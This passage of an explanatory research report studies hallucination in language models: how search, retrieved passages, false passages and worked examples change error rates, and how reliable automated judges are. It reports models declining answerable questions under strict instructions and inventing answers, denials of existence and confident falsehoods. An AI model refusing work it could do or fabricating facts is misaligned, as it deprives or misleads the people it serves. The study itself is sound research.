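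The comparison is also slightly inexact because the simulated user writes each follow-up in response to the conversation so far. The two conditions share their opening questions, but their later questions may differ, which could matter because hallucination rates changed from one turn to the next.

All these figures are for models from November and December 2025. Without search or extended reasoning, OpenAI's average on the benchmark fell from 71.8% with GPT-5, released in August 2025, to 58.8% with GPT-5.2 four months later. Late-2026 models are probably better again, which would leave fewer errors for search to remove, though newer models may also search and read more carefully.

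Developers' reports do not always give enough detail to answer the question. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (September 2026) quoted two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, on the system card for GPT-6 Astra, the technical document released with the model. They said that it gave "barely any details" of OpenAI's internal hallucination test and omitted even the number of questions.

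### Real sources that don't support the claim

On the research questions, search cut reference failures from 38.6% of claims to 7.0% for Opus, and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. Content-grounding failures fell by a smaller proportion, from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus and from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2.

The two sets of figures overlap because the judge's published instructions require it to record a content failure whenever the reference fails, since a nonexistent source can't support a claim. Subtracting the reference failures from all hallucinated claims leaves those that cite a real, correctly identified source that doesn't support them.

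| Share of research claims (%) | Source missing or misidentified | Source correct, claim unsupported | All hallucinated claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 45.4 | 84.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0 | 22.6 | 29.6 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1 | 47.2 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4 | 46.2 | 52.6 |

GPT-5.2 improved almost entirely because more of its references were correct. The share of all its claims that cited a correct source but weren't supported by it barely changed. Its reading of sources may still have improved, since with search it cited more real sources and so had more chances to misreport one. Among claims with a correct reference, the share without support fell from about 66% to 49%. For Opus, it fell from 74% to 24%.

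The SimpleQA error described earlier shows how such a claim can pass the reference check but fail the content check. In a sample conversation on the HalluHard benchmark's website, *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, a user asks for a straightforward way to test for hallucinations, and the model recommends SimpleQA. The judge first looks for the source and finds *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. The authors and year match, so the reference passes. The judge then reads the paper and finds that it contradicts the model's phrase "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper does support the model's description of the questions as challenging and diverse, but the claim fails because every part of it needs support.

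A reader who only checked that the paper existed would have accepted the citation, and a reader who saw only a summary in search results might have too. The error could have led someone who wanted to test a chatbot on current events to choose the wrong benchmark.

Sometimes a model cites a relevant source but overstates what it supports. In one of the law answers, a model cited a trademark decision about the product name "Fish-Fri" for a general rule on when puns and double meanings count as descriptive. The court had discussed the phonetic spelling of that one name. The automated judge accepted the claim, but the human annotator rejected it because the model had extrapolated the general rule itself.

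Fan and colleagues suggest that paper titles appear all over the web, while the details are often only in the full text. Many of the papers are PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links their searches returned. A model can therefore confirm that a paper exists but still have to guess its findings. The researchers also noticed that Claude cited encyclopedic sources more often, while GPT cited research papers more often. So Opus's rate may be lower partly because it chose sources that are easier to read, and GPT-5.2 might have done better with the same sources.

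### How much the result depends on the judge

HalluHard's results all come from one automated judge, and a different judge could have found a much larger or smaller effect. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (August 2026) shows how much judges' results can differ. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat took answers that models had already written from source documents, edited them to remove unsupported claims, and asked three language models to judge the same answers before and after the edits. They did not switch retrieval on or off.

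The answers came from RAGTruth, a collection in which people have marked every unsupported passage. A detector flagged 916 of the answers as likely to contain errors. The researchers split these into 7,926 claims, and another model checked each claim against the source. If a claim appeared unsupported, the system deleted it, replaced it with text from the source, or rewrote it. One source said that a woman could go to prison for 15 years, and the answer added that police had arrested her on March 26. Deletion removed the whole sentence, while the rewrite dropped the date and kept "She could face 15 years in prison."

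Each judge labeled an answer as hallucinated if it found at least one unsupported passage. The table shows the results for rewriting.

| Judge | Original answers flagged | Rewritten answers flagged | Reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 93.6% | 65.2% | 28.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.4% | 70.5% | 20.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 99.2% | 97.7% | 1.5 |

A short calculation explains much of the gap. Let *t* be the true share of faulty answers, *f* the share of sound answers that a judge wrongly flags, and *m* the share of faulty answers that it misses. The judge then reports a rate of

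$$t(1-m) + (1-t)f \;=\; f + (1-f-m)\,t$$

If the judge's false-alarm rate *f* and miss rate *m* stay the same before and after the change, the measured reduction is the true reduction multiplied by 1 − *f* − *m*. With both rates at 12%, a true fall of 30 points would be measured as about 23. Gemma flagged 97.7% of the answers that human annotators had marked as clean, so its multiplier is about 2%. Even fixing every answer would have lowered the share it flagged by only about 1.5 points.

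Qwen's rate, by contrast, fell further than expected. Qwen flagged 74.4% of the clean answers, so a perfect repair should have lowered its rate to about 74%, but rewriting lowered it to 65.2%. Its false alarms must have become rarer too, probably because the edits removed material that Qwen had flagged but the annotators had not. The system edited 83.5% of the answers that the annotators had marked as clean. All three judges gave their best scores to deletion, which kept an average of only 64.3% of the original text, compared with 80.1% for rewriting. Part of the measured improvement may therefore have come simply from the answers containing less.

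The judges agreed that every kind of repair helped, and they ranked the three kinds in the same order. But they often disagreed about individual answers. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.07 to 0.48 between pairs of judges. Kappa between each judge and the human labels on the original answers was 0.32 for Qwen, 0.20 for Llama and 0.03 for Gemma. Mulakkayala and colleagues conclude that their results are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

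HalluHard's judge agrees with human annotators much more closely, and it checks one claim at a time, so a single objection doesn't make a whole answer count as wrong. A few percent of wrong verdicts can't explain the drops of more than 50 points for Opus in research and medicine. The smaller differences are less certain, particularly if the judge makes different mistakes with and without search. For example, it rejected a reference that a human annotator accepted, because the model gave the page numbers as 637–644 and the publisher's record gave 637–645. A model that has just found the record online is less likely to make that mistake than one that cites from memory, so the judge's strictness about such details probably makes search look somewhat more useful than it is.

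Showing a judge what human annotators count as an error can improve it. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes a new judge built by the company Vectara that draws on a pool of human-annotated hallucinations. Vectara had ranked models since 2023 with its own detection program.

### Which text made the difference

Switching on search changes many things at once. The model may read ten pages or none, the quality of those pages varies, and the model may cite different sources and make different claims as a result. Opus's error rate in medicine falls from 85.6% to 29.2% with search, but we can't tell from this comparison which pages were responsible or whether others introduced new errors. The net fall of 56 points could mean that search corrected 56 claims in every hundred and made none wrong, or that it corrected 66 and made 10 wrong.

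Comparing results with retrieval on and off also can't show which part of the system to improve. Suppose a system with search still gets 30% of its answers wrong. It could be finding sufficient context only half the time, with an error rate of 10% when it does and 50% when it doesn't. It could also reach 30% by finding sufficient context 90% of the time but often misreading it, with an error rate of 28% when it finds sufficient context and 48% when it doesn't. A better search engine could help a great deal in the first case but hardly at all in the second. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to choose the passages themselves and change them while keeping the question the same.

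## Experiments that vary the quality of the retrieved passages

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorted models' answers by whether the context held enough information to answer the question, in order to separate failures of search from failures of reading. Later experiments gave models passages that were off topic, nearly relevant or false, and some of the results seem to contradict one another.

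### What counts as sufficient context

For a question *Q* and a context *C*, the definition is

$$C \text{ is sufficient for } Q \iff \text{there is an } A' \text{ that plausibly answers } Q \text{, given } C$$

A plausible answer is one of the right kind, such as a place for a question about where someone was born. If the question is which country Ali lives in, a context with only the fact that Ali lives in Paris is insufficient, because there is a Paris in Texas as well as in France. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient, because no train runs from Texas to France.

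The model may have to combine several facts, but the context must contain all of them. For example, the fact that Bob's mother was born in New York is not enough to determine where Bob was born. The model could work it out if the context also included the facts that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

The definition allows sufficient context to be false. If a warranty page has a misprinted term, the page is still sufficient, and a model that copies the misprint will answer incorrectly. The label depends only on the question and the text, which has the advantage that a system can apply it to a new question before anyone knows the right answer.

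Labeling contexts by hand is slow, so Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro instead. They checked its accuracy on 115 pairs of questions and contexts that people had labeled. Many were difficult because the context mentioned the subject of the question without answering it. Gemini matched 93.0% of the labels when its prompt included a worked example, and 87.0% without one. A simple check for whether the known answer appeared in the context matched 80.9%. With so few pairs, Gemini's true accuracy with the worked example could be anywhere from about 87% to 96%.

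### Wrong answers where the model should have declined

Joren and colleagues tested models from 2024 on three sets of questions with known answers. In one set, Musique, each question combines two to four simpler ones and comes with 20 passages. Even so, a rater judged the passages insufficient to answer 55.4% of the questions.

Retrieval raised the share of correct answers, but it also made the models less likely to decline to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieved passages and 52% with them. The rate fell from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

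A model that abstains less often may give more correct answers rather than more wrong ones. Gemini declined every question closed-book, so every wrong answer it gave with retrieval was new. GPT-4o's abstentions fell by only 3.2 points, so its wrong answers cannot have risen by more than that, and they fell if its correct answers rose by more than 3.2 points.

When the context was insufficient, all the models gave many wrong answers instead of declining to answer. Wrong answers also usually outnumbered abstentions when the context was sufficient. Some of these errors occurred because the model failed to combine facts or do simple arithmetic, and some because the passage disagreed with the reference answer, so a better search engine could not have fixed them.

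The models also answered correctly between 35% and 62% of the time when the context was insufficient. Many of these answers probably came from training, and some were lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions. In other cases the passages supplied only part of the answer and the model filled in the rest. For example, one question was about which role an actress in a certain film had played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The context listed the film's actresses but not their television roles, so the model had to recall those from training.

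### Questions about things newer than the model

Those questions all had answers, so the experiment could not show how models treat questions they have no means of answering. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tests this with the wiki of the video game Minecraft. The models could search only the version of the wiki from March 31, 2025. That version could answer 700 of the questions. The other 300 were about features whose pages appeared later, in most cases also after the models were trained.

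One question was how many armor points a horse gets from copper armor. The correct answer is 4, but the older pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor. Copper was added in July 2025. After one search, Gemma 4 31B replied that the context did not contain the answer and listed the four types it had found. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armor was not a recognized item and would give 0 points. Without a search, Llama 3.3 70B answered 8.

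Thakur and colleagues call the second kind of reply a premise denial and do not count it as a correct abstention. The armor exists, so the reply is a false statement presented as fact. Nothing the model had read supported the reply, since a page from March cannot show what the game contains in July.

The researchers tested 27 models in 40 configurations, running some models with extended reasoning both on and off. They always instructed the model to decline if it lacked the answer, and with retrieval they allowed it to use its own knowledge as well as the passages. The model received five passages in the single-search condition. In the repeated-search condition, it could request up to two more rounds of retrieval if it judged those five insufficient.

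| Average over 40 configurations (%) | No retrieval | Single search | Repeated search |
|---|---|---|---|
| *300 unanswerable questions* | | | |
| Admits it does not know | 17.1 | 56.4 | 46.4 |
| Denies that the thing exists | 32.4 | 13.8 | 17.5 |
| Gives an answer | 50.5 | 29.8 | 36.1 |
| *700 answerable questions* | | | |
| Attempts an answer | 90.6 | 97.3 | 97.9 |
| Answer accuracy | 24.3 | 68.5 | 69.3 |

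A single search more than tripled the rate of correct abstention, and the increase was statistically significant in 38 of the 40 configurations. The passages probably make the gap easier to detect. For example, a retrieved list of four kinds of horse armor that omits copper gives the model a clue it would not have if it worked from memory. Accuracy on the answerable questions also nearly tripled, so the models were not simply declining to answer more questions of every kind.

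The additional rounds undid part of the gain. Correct abstention fell significantly in 30 configurations, while accuracy barely changed. In one example, a player asked about the variants of the Sulfur Cube, a creature added to the game after the cutoff. GPT-OSS 120B invented three variants from memory, then correctly declined after one search. When it could search again, it found a page about the older Magma Cube, treated the two as the same creature, and described three sizes instead of the Sulfur Cube's twelve variants.

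Even after a single search, the models gave made-up answers to almost three in ten unanswerable questions, which confirms the problem that Joren and colleagues found. Newer and larger models were not clearly better at declining to answer such questions. But the 27 models did not include the largest ones from the leading laboratories, which may behave differently.

### Declining questions the model could have answered

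Two other experiments found that retrieval lowered accuracy because it made the models decline to answer too often. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on 37 questions about well-known facts. Some questions appeared more than once and each ran three times, for 147 runs per condition. Fasolino instructed the model to use its own knowledge in the closed-book condition. In the other conditions, the model had to answer only from the supplied context or say "Not enough information".

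The model answered correctly in 83.7% of runs without retrieved passages and 77.6% with them. When asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, it correctly named the San Francisco 49ers from memory, but said it lacked enough information when given passages that did not mention the team. When Fasolino gave it three true passages on unrelated subjects, it declined to answer in all 147 runs, including on questions it had answered correctly without passages.

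The six-point difference amounts to only nine runs, too few to establish that ordinary retrieval lowers accuracy, and the two conditions also used different instructions. The refusals with unrelated passages are much less likely to be due to chance.

*MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) reports a larger loss on harder material. Munin is an open-source assistant that lets a research group search its own collection of papers. The researchers used 199 multiple-choice biology questions, each based on a paper in the collection, to compare a closed-book model, the same model with the five best-matching abstracts in its prompt, and the full Munin system, which can search repeatedly and read whole papers.

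With the five abstracts, accuracy fell from 38.7% to 21.1% for Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B and from 33.7% to 12.6% for its Qwen3.6 35B, as both models began to decline far more questions. Accuracy for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b fell from 40.7% to 10.1%, but this drop is less informative because the model ended its turn without giving a final answer in 162 of 199 cases.

This is evidence against pasting in a few abstracts, not against retrieval in general. Abstracts often leave out the details needed to answer such questions, so the context could be insufficient even when the search found the right paper. An earlier version of Munin summarized the retrieved passages, which removed the numbers needed to answer the questions, and the model declined to answer more often as a result. The full system reached about 87% with both Qwen models. Without internet access, it reached 66% and 70%, far above the closed-book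 results.

### What explains the different results

The instructions account for much of the difference. Thakur and colleagues took 542 of their questions, gave six models the single best-matching passage for each, and varied the instructions. When the instructions allowed the models to use their own knowledge, they declined 5–19% of the answerable questions, depending on the configuration. When the instructions restricted them to the passage, they declined 33–78% of the answerable questions and 93–99% of the unanswerable ones. A test containing only unanswerable questions would therefore have given the restricted models excellent scores. The passage was the right one for only 46% of the answerable questions, so a model that followed the stricter instructions had to decline many of them, even if it had learned the answers in training.

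The effect of retrieval also depends on what the model can already answer. Llama 3.1 8B was right closed-book on about five-sixths of Fasolino's runs, so retrieval had few errors to fix and many correct answers to spoil. On the answerable Minecraft questions, closed-book accuracy averaged only 24.3%, leaving more errors to fix. The break-even condition also implies that the search has to succeed more often when the closed-book error rate is lower.

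Scoring also affects the results, so the table uses the published rates to separate wrong answers from refusals. The closed-book figure for Qwen3.6 in the third column includes eight replies that the researchers could not parse.

| Share of all runs or questions (%) | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, closed-book | 83.7 | 16.3 | 0 | 67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, retrieved passages | 77.6 | 10.2 | 12.2 | 67 |
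| Qwen3.8 27B, closed-book | 38.7 | 57.3 | 4.0 | −19 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, five abstracts | 21.1 | 29.1 | 49.7 | −8 |
| Qwen3.6 35B, closed-book | 33.7 | 39.7 | 26.6 | −6 |
| Qwen3.6 35B, five abstracts | 12.6 | 12.6 | 74.9 | 0 |

With retrieval, all three models gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. If each right answer adds a point and each wrong answer subtracts one, retrieval left Llama's score unchanged and raised the scores of both Qwen models. With a larger penalty for wrong answers, it raised all three scores.

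Most of the improvement for the Qwen models came from answering fewer questions. When Qwen3.8 did answer, it was right 40% of the time closed-book and 42% with the abstracts. The closed-book scores also include some lucky guesses, because the questions were multiple-choice.

Joren and colleagues found fewer abstentions with retrieval and Thakur and colleagues found more because they used different questions. Joren and colleagues used only answerable questions, while in Thakur and colleagues' experiment abstentions tripled on unanswerable ones. In that experiment, retrieval also reduced abstentions on the answerable Minecraft questions, from 9.4% to 2.7%. The abstention rates without retrieval differed too, which matters because a model that declines every question closed-book can only decline fewer with retrieval.

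The size of the increase depends on whether premise denials count as abstentions. If they do, a single search raises the rate from 49.5% to 70.2%, a gain of 21 points instead of 39. The choice can also change which models look best. Without premise denials, Command A abstains correctly on 69.7% of the unanswerable questions and the Qwen3.5 models on 35.1%. With them, the Qwen3.5 models score slightly higher than Command A, 73.9% compared with 72.0%.

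Retrieval can lead to two opposite failures. A model may answer when neither the passages nor its training supports an answer, or it may refuse a question it could have answered. Instructions that reduce one failure tend to increase the other, so a test that measures only one can make a poor system look good.

Training has a similar effect. Trust-Align 3B, a small model trained to decline when the documents lack the answer, correctly declined 89.3% of the unanswerable Minecraft questions, compared with 35.7% for its base model. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Other models without this training averaged 65.7% accuracy on the questions it refused.

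### Passages that are close to the subject but do not help

A model can easily ignore unrelated passages, but it can use details from a passage about something similar in place of the missing fact. In the copper armor example, Qwen3 32B then wrote that the player might mean golden horse armor, which gives 7 points.

Thakur and colleagues tested this by removing the short scene from the older game that normally opens each question, such as a player riding a horse toward a fence. The scene steers the search toward familiar pages, and for 71.3% of the unanswerable questions the search returned at least one of the passages the scene was based on. Without the scenes, correct abstention across ten models rose from 50.9% to 57.4%. It rose for every model, and the models attempted the answerable questions about as often as before. The scene had appeared in the prompt as well as in the search query,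 so it might have distracted the models directly.

Retrieving more text has a similar drawback. With one passage, Qwen3.5 27B was 58.5% accurate on the answerable questions and correctly declined 43.7% of the unanswerable ones. With ten passages, its accuracy rose to 79.9%, but correct abstentions fell to 26.3%. The additional passages often contained an answer that the first one lacked, but when no answer existed, they gave the model more material for making one up. Llama 3.3 70B showed the same pattern, but Qwen3 32B did not.

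This may also explain part of the harm from repeated searching. Among 11 models that the researchers tested both ways, the rate of correct abstention was 56.8% with five passages, 51.7% with ten from a single search, and 44.9% with repeated searches. So some of the fall comes from having more text. With repeated searching, the model also has to judge whether the context is sufficient, which may shift its attention from whether to answer to what to look up next.

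More sophisticated search made the models slightly more accurate but worse at abstaining when they should. The researchers had one model rewrite each question into better search queries and another reorder the results by relevance. Average accuracy for 12 models rose from 70.1% to 71.4%, while correct abstention fell from 54.7% to 49.8%. Correct abstention fell for all 12 models, though for most of them the fall was too small to be significant on its own. Better search presumably also finds closer substitutes when the right passage does not exist.

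### False passages

A passage with a false answer can meet the definition of sufficient context, so the rater would not flag it. Fasolino studied such passages by editing the text after the search returned it. A program swapped names (for example, replacing Paris with Madrid as the location of the Eiffel Tower), changed numbers or inserted a "not". It could edit a passage only if it found something suitable to change, so the results count the passages it actually altered.

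| Passages altered, out of three | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers lost (%) | 0.4 | 35.7 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| Replies that repeat the false material (%) | 0 | 10.8 | 23.5 | 15.2 |
| Replies that decline (%) | 31.3 | 34.8 | 46.0 | 62.9 |

The first row covers only cases in which the model answered correctly with the original passages. The other two rows cover all runs, and some replies appear in both because the model quoted the false value and then said the context was insufficient. The columns also contain different mixes of questions, since some passages were easier to edit than others.

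When given false passages, the model failed on most of the questions it had otherwise answered correctly, but it usually refused to answer rather than repeat the falsehood. The edits may have made the falsehoods easier to reject, because swapping single words can make a passage contradict itself. One altered passage placed the Eiffel Tower in "Madrid, Germany". The model repeated swapped names and numbers 15.2% of the time, but inserted negations only 1.1% of the time.

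More coherent falsehoods had a different effect in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026), where a language model wrote false passages in the confident tone of an encyclopedia. The models being tested were instructed to choose the most reliable information if passages conflicted, but the instructions did not suggest declining to answer. The 100 questions came from TruthfulQA, a collection built around common misconceptions. GPT-4o answered 74 of them correctly without any passages, and the analysis followed how it answered those 74 when passages were supplied.

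GPT-4o lost 37.8% of its correct answers when given three genuine passages from Wikipedia. The loss rose to 41.9% when one passage was false, 45.9% when two were, and 56.8% when all three were. Llama 3.1 8B lost 41.7% with genuine passages and 56.3% with false ones. When asked how many neurons the human brain has, one model correctly answered about 86 billion from memory but changed its answer to 97 billion after reading false passages. On another question, it kept its correct answer that Harvard is older than Newton's laws of motion, despite false passages.

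The confidence ratings suggest that many of the losses with genuine passages were not fabrications. The scoring counted any reply that failed to state the right fact as wrong, including an uncertain one. Yigit-Sert rated the language of each wrong answer as hedged (0), neutral (1) or assertive (2). GPT-4o's average rating was 1.607 points higher with all-false passages than with genuine ones. Since no rating can exceed 2, its average with genuine passages was at most 0.393, so at least three-fifths of those errors were hedged. With all-false passages, most of its errors were assertive.

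A confident error lacks the hesitation that could warn a reader. The size of the effect is uncertain because one person rated the confidence by hand and the averages are based on a few dozen errors. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 are both from 2024, and newer models may be harder to mislead. Real misinformation may also be more or less persuasive than passages written for the experiment.

### Predicting when retrieval will help

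Joren and colleagues tried to reduce wrong answers by predicting which ones were likely to be wrong and withholding them. They used logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to combine the label for sufficient context with the language model's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. The system declines to answer when the resulting score falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the system answer fewer questions but get a larger share of them right.

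Compared with using the model's confidence alone, this method raised the share of answered questions that were correct by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma. Both methods answered the same share of questions, so the gain does not come merely from declining more. The largest gains were on HotPotQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia. For Gemma 2 27B on Musique, the label for sufficient context added nothing, probably because the model got so few of those questions right that low confidence already identified most of the errors.

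A system can also make this check as part of its search. In Munin, the component that reads papers must find a supporting sentence before it answers, and must report when the collection has no suitable source. Fischer and colleagues tested this by removing the source papers for 50 questions and turning off internet access. Of the questions each model had answered correctly with the paper present, the system now declined 88% with Qwen3.6, 89% with Qwen3.8 and 80% with gpt-oss-20b. These percentages come from only 20 to 32 questions per model. In an earlier comparison, correct abstention rose from 20% to 67% with an upgrade that added the report of a missing source. Repeated searching therefore does not have to weaken abstention if the system requires evidence before it answers.

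An easier way to predict whether retrieval will help is to look at how well known the fact is. Thakur and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Alex Mallen and others, which found that retrieval helps with less popular facts that models struggle to recall. Fasolino's questions, by contrast, are about famous people and places. But popularity depends on the question, so it can't be used to tell whether a particular search returned anything useful.

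Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *URAG*, examined whether a model's uncertainty could serve as a warning. They turned tasks from five fields, including medicine and programming, into multiple-choice questions and applied conformal prediction, a statistical method that returns a set of possible answers instead of one. In one version, the set for a question *x* is

$$S(x) = \{\, c : 1 - p_c(x) \le \hat q \,\}$$

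where *p<sub>c</sub>*(*x*) is the probability the model gives to option *c*. The researchers set the threshold *q̂* using other questions with known answers, so that the set contains the right option at least, say, 90% of the time. Suppose the model gives four options probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04, and the threshold is 0.85. The set then contains the first two options, because only their probabilities are at least 0.15. A larger set means that the model is less certain.

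Across eight retrieval methods, higher accuracy often came with smaller sets. This relationship broke down when the retrieved text was irrelevant, particularly if the model could not have answered from training. Retrieving more documents could also produce more confident errors. The researchers give the example of a question about whether pregnant women can drink coffee. The search returns one document that says coffee is safe and another that warns against too much. The model gives a confident answer based only on the first, although the second should have lowered its confidence.

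## Experiments with worked examples in the prompt

Worked examples show a model the format of a good answer, the range of possible answers and how to reason toward one, but they supply a missing fact only if they contain it. Suppose the appliance maker's chatbot has no policy document when the customer asks about the dishwasher pump that failed after 26 months. The table gives plausible replies under three prompts.

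| Example in the prompt | Plausible reply to the customer |
|---|---|
| None | Most warranties last two years, so yours has probably expired. |
| A toaster that failed after 14 months, with a 12-month warranty | Your dishwasher's warranty lasted 24 months, so it has expired. We can repair the machine at our standard rate. |
| A dishwasher door seal that failed after 31 months, with a reply that parts coverage lasts 36 months and labor coverage 24 | We will send you a free pump, but you will have to pay for the fitting. |

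The toaster example only makes a guess look more official, which is arguably worse for the customer. The door seal example contains the two terms the model lacked, so the third reply states them correctly. But the reply leaves out the exclusion for incorrect installation, because the example doesn't include it.

In *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, Bodner (2026) reports the results of asking a model one question with three different prompts. The model, TypeSafe's Jev, reads a text and a fixed list of options and returns a probability for each option. Here it had to categorize a bank customer's message about a top-up. With no examples, Jev gave 68% to "top-up failed", which was wrong. With three similar messages and their correct categories in the prompt, it gave 99% to the right category. When Bodner gave the same three messages wrong categories, Jev gave 82% to "pending top-up", which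 was also wrong.

Only 55 of 800 requests followed this full pattern, so the message is an illustration, not a typical result. Over 1,200 requests, correct examples turned 149 wrong answers right and 14 right answers wrong, while over 800 requests, wrong examples turned 9 wrong answers right and 277 right answers wrong.

### Similar examples and wrong answers

Four findings from 2021 to 2023 shaped this research, and they seem to conflict.

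*What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?* (2021) found that GPT-3's performance varied with the choice of examples. Retrieving the examples most similar to the question worked much better than picking them at random, and retrieving from a larger pool helped further.

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) replaced the answers in the examples with random ones, and accuracy on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks barely fell. The examples seemed to help by showing the possible answers, the kind of text to expect and the format. When the model had no other way to know the possible answers, examples with random English words as answers still worked better than examples without answers.

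*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reversed the answers in the worked examples instead, for example by labeling positive reviews negative. As the share of reversed answers rose, accuracy fell for large models but often not for small ones.

*Z-ICL* (2022) included the test question itself as a worked example in the prompt. Models gave the same answer as the example more than 90% of the time when that answer was right and more than 70% when it was wrong.

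These findings can be explained by what a model could learn from the wrong answers. Random answers on loosely related examples contradict one another, so the model finds no rule in them and falls back on its training. Reversed answers form a consistent rule, which a capable enough model can follow. When an example is nearly identical to the question, the model can copy its answer without learning a rule. Choosing similar examples makes copying more likely, which helps as long as the answers are right. *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) supports this explanation, reporting that random answers on similar examples lowered accuracy substantially on almost every dataset.

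### Retests on newer models

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) tested eight small models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and none adopted a reversed rule, though their accuracy fell. Current large models can learn much more than format from examples. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) had models track positions on an unfamiliar network whose points were named after fruit. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% accuracy with 32 examples, even with its extended reasoning turned off.

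Bodner's November 2026 experiments cover the effect of wrong answers most thoroughly. Bodner tested Jev, six other decision models and OpenAI's gpt-6-luna chat model. Correct retrieved examples raised accuracy on new questions by 7.7 points for Jev and 12.2 points for gpt-6-luna, which was tested on only one dataset. Correct examples also reliably helped four of the six other decision models.

To separate the effects of losing good evidence and adding bad evidence, Bodner used 1,057 questions, each with three correct examples in the prompt. Deleting examples lowered scores by an average of 13.1 points less than changing their answers to wrong ones. Wrong answers that all pointed to the same option lowered scores by 13.2 points more than wrong answers spread over several options, as the account above predicts.

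A real archive would contain both right and wrong answers. When Bodner gave 30% of the stored examples a wrong but similar category, accuracy fell by 7.0 points for Jev, 11.7 for gpt-6-luna and an average of 12.6 for the other six models. Four of those six did worse than with no examples. With 10% wrong, Jev lost only 1.8 points, and the examples still helped considerably.

*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the language model itself contributes by comparing two models with a simple vote among the same retrieved examples. The texts were political, and people had already sorted them into categories. On reports of violence in Pakistan, 20 similar examples raised the score of Mistral 7B, a small model, from 0.548 to 0.774 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The vote alone achieved 93% of that gain, and 75% of the corresponding gain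 on sentences from party platforms. The models improved on the vote most when it was close, and not at all when all the examples agreed.

So the theory of nearest-neighbor voting describes much of what these two models did with retrieved examples, including their weakness when many recorded outcomes are wrong in the same direction. Both models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may rely less on voting.

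### Correct examples that lower accuracy

Examples help less when the model can already do the task. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) retrieved eight worked solutions for each reasoning problem and found that strong models usually did no better with them than with no examples. The few gains from varying the number of examples were around 0.2 points. The study concludes that the examples mainly helped these models match the expected output format.

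Reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, did even worse. In *From Harm to Help* (2025), one correct worked solution lowered their accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition by roughly 6–16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, three examples lowered accuracy by 4–8%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the result might not hold for the strongest current ones.

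The effect also depends on the type of text. Across the models in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026), examples added an average of 23.9 points on news but only 3.4 on legal text, and Llama 3.3 70B got worse on both. Bodner found that Perplexity's Decider Flash classified 98.9% of a set of Scottish lease clauses correctly without examples, but only 28.0% with three correctly labeled examples. When the same examples had wrong labels, it scored 96.9%. The model seems to have avoided whichever option the examples supported, and Bodner doesn't have an explanation.

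### Testing examples against hallucination

Nearly all studies of worked examples measure accuracy rather than fabrication, often on tasks where the model only picks from a list and cannot invent a source or a fact. Models with similar accuracy can hallucinate at very different rates, as OpenAI's two models did on SimpleQA. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described 38.8% of the subjects correctly, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%.

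*Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* reports that GPT-4o, without examples, attributed past events to the current visit, so the researchers added examples to the prompt. This observation is useful, but it came from practice rather than a controlled test. *Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization* reports modest gains from examples, but on measures of how closely a summary resembles one written by people.

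The most direct test is in *Med-HEAL* (Liao, Franco and colleagues, June 2026), which used 962 questions about patients' hospital discharge notes, such as how doctors had treated a fracture. BioMistral 7B, a small medical model, first answered the questions. GPT-4o then compared its answers with reference answers that clinicians had verified, and marked 348 as wrong. The study calls all of these hallucinations, which is broader than the usual meaning. For example, an answer that lists only two of a patient's four medicines counts, even if it contains nothing false.

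The researchers then tested five open models. For each question, they found the most similar discharge note in a separate set of examples and added its question and answer to the prompt. They tried adding a correct answer, a past mistake with its correction, or one of each. In a fourth method, self-critique, the model checked its first answer for errors. If it found one, it wrote a new answer using its critique and a retrieved correct answer, then kept whichever version it judged better. This resembles the revise step of case-based reasoning, except that nobody outside the model tests the draft.

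| Answers GPT-4o judged correct (%) | No example | Correct answer | Past mistake, corrected | One of each | Self-critique and a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral 7B | 53.8 | 52.2 | 49.7 | 48.4 | 50.8 |
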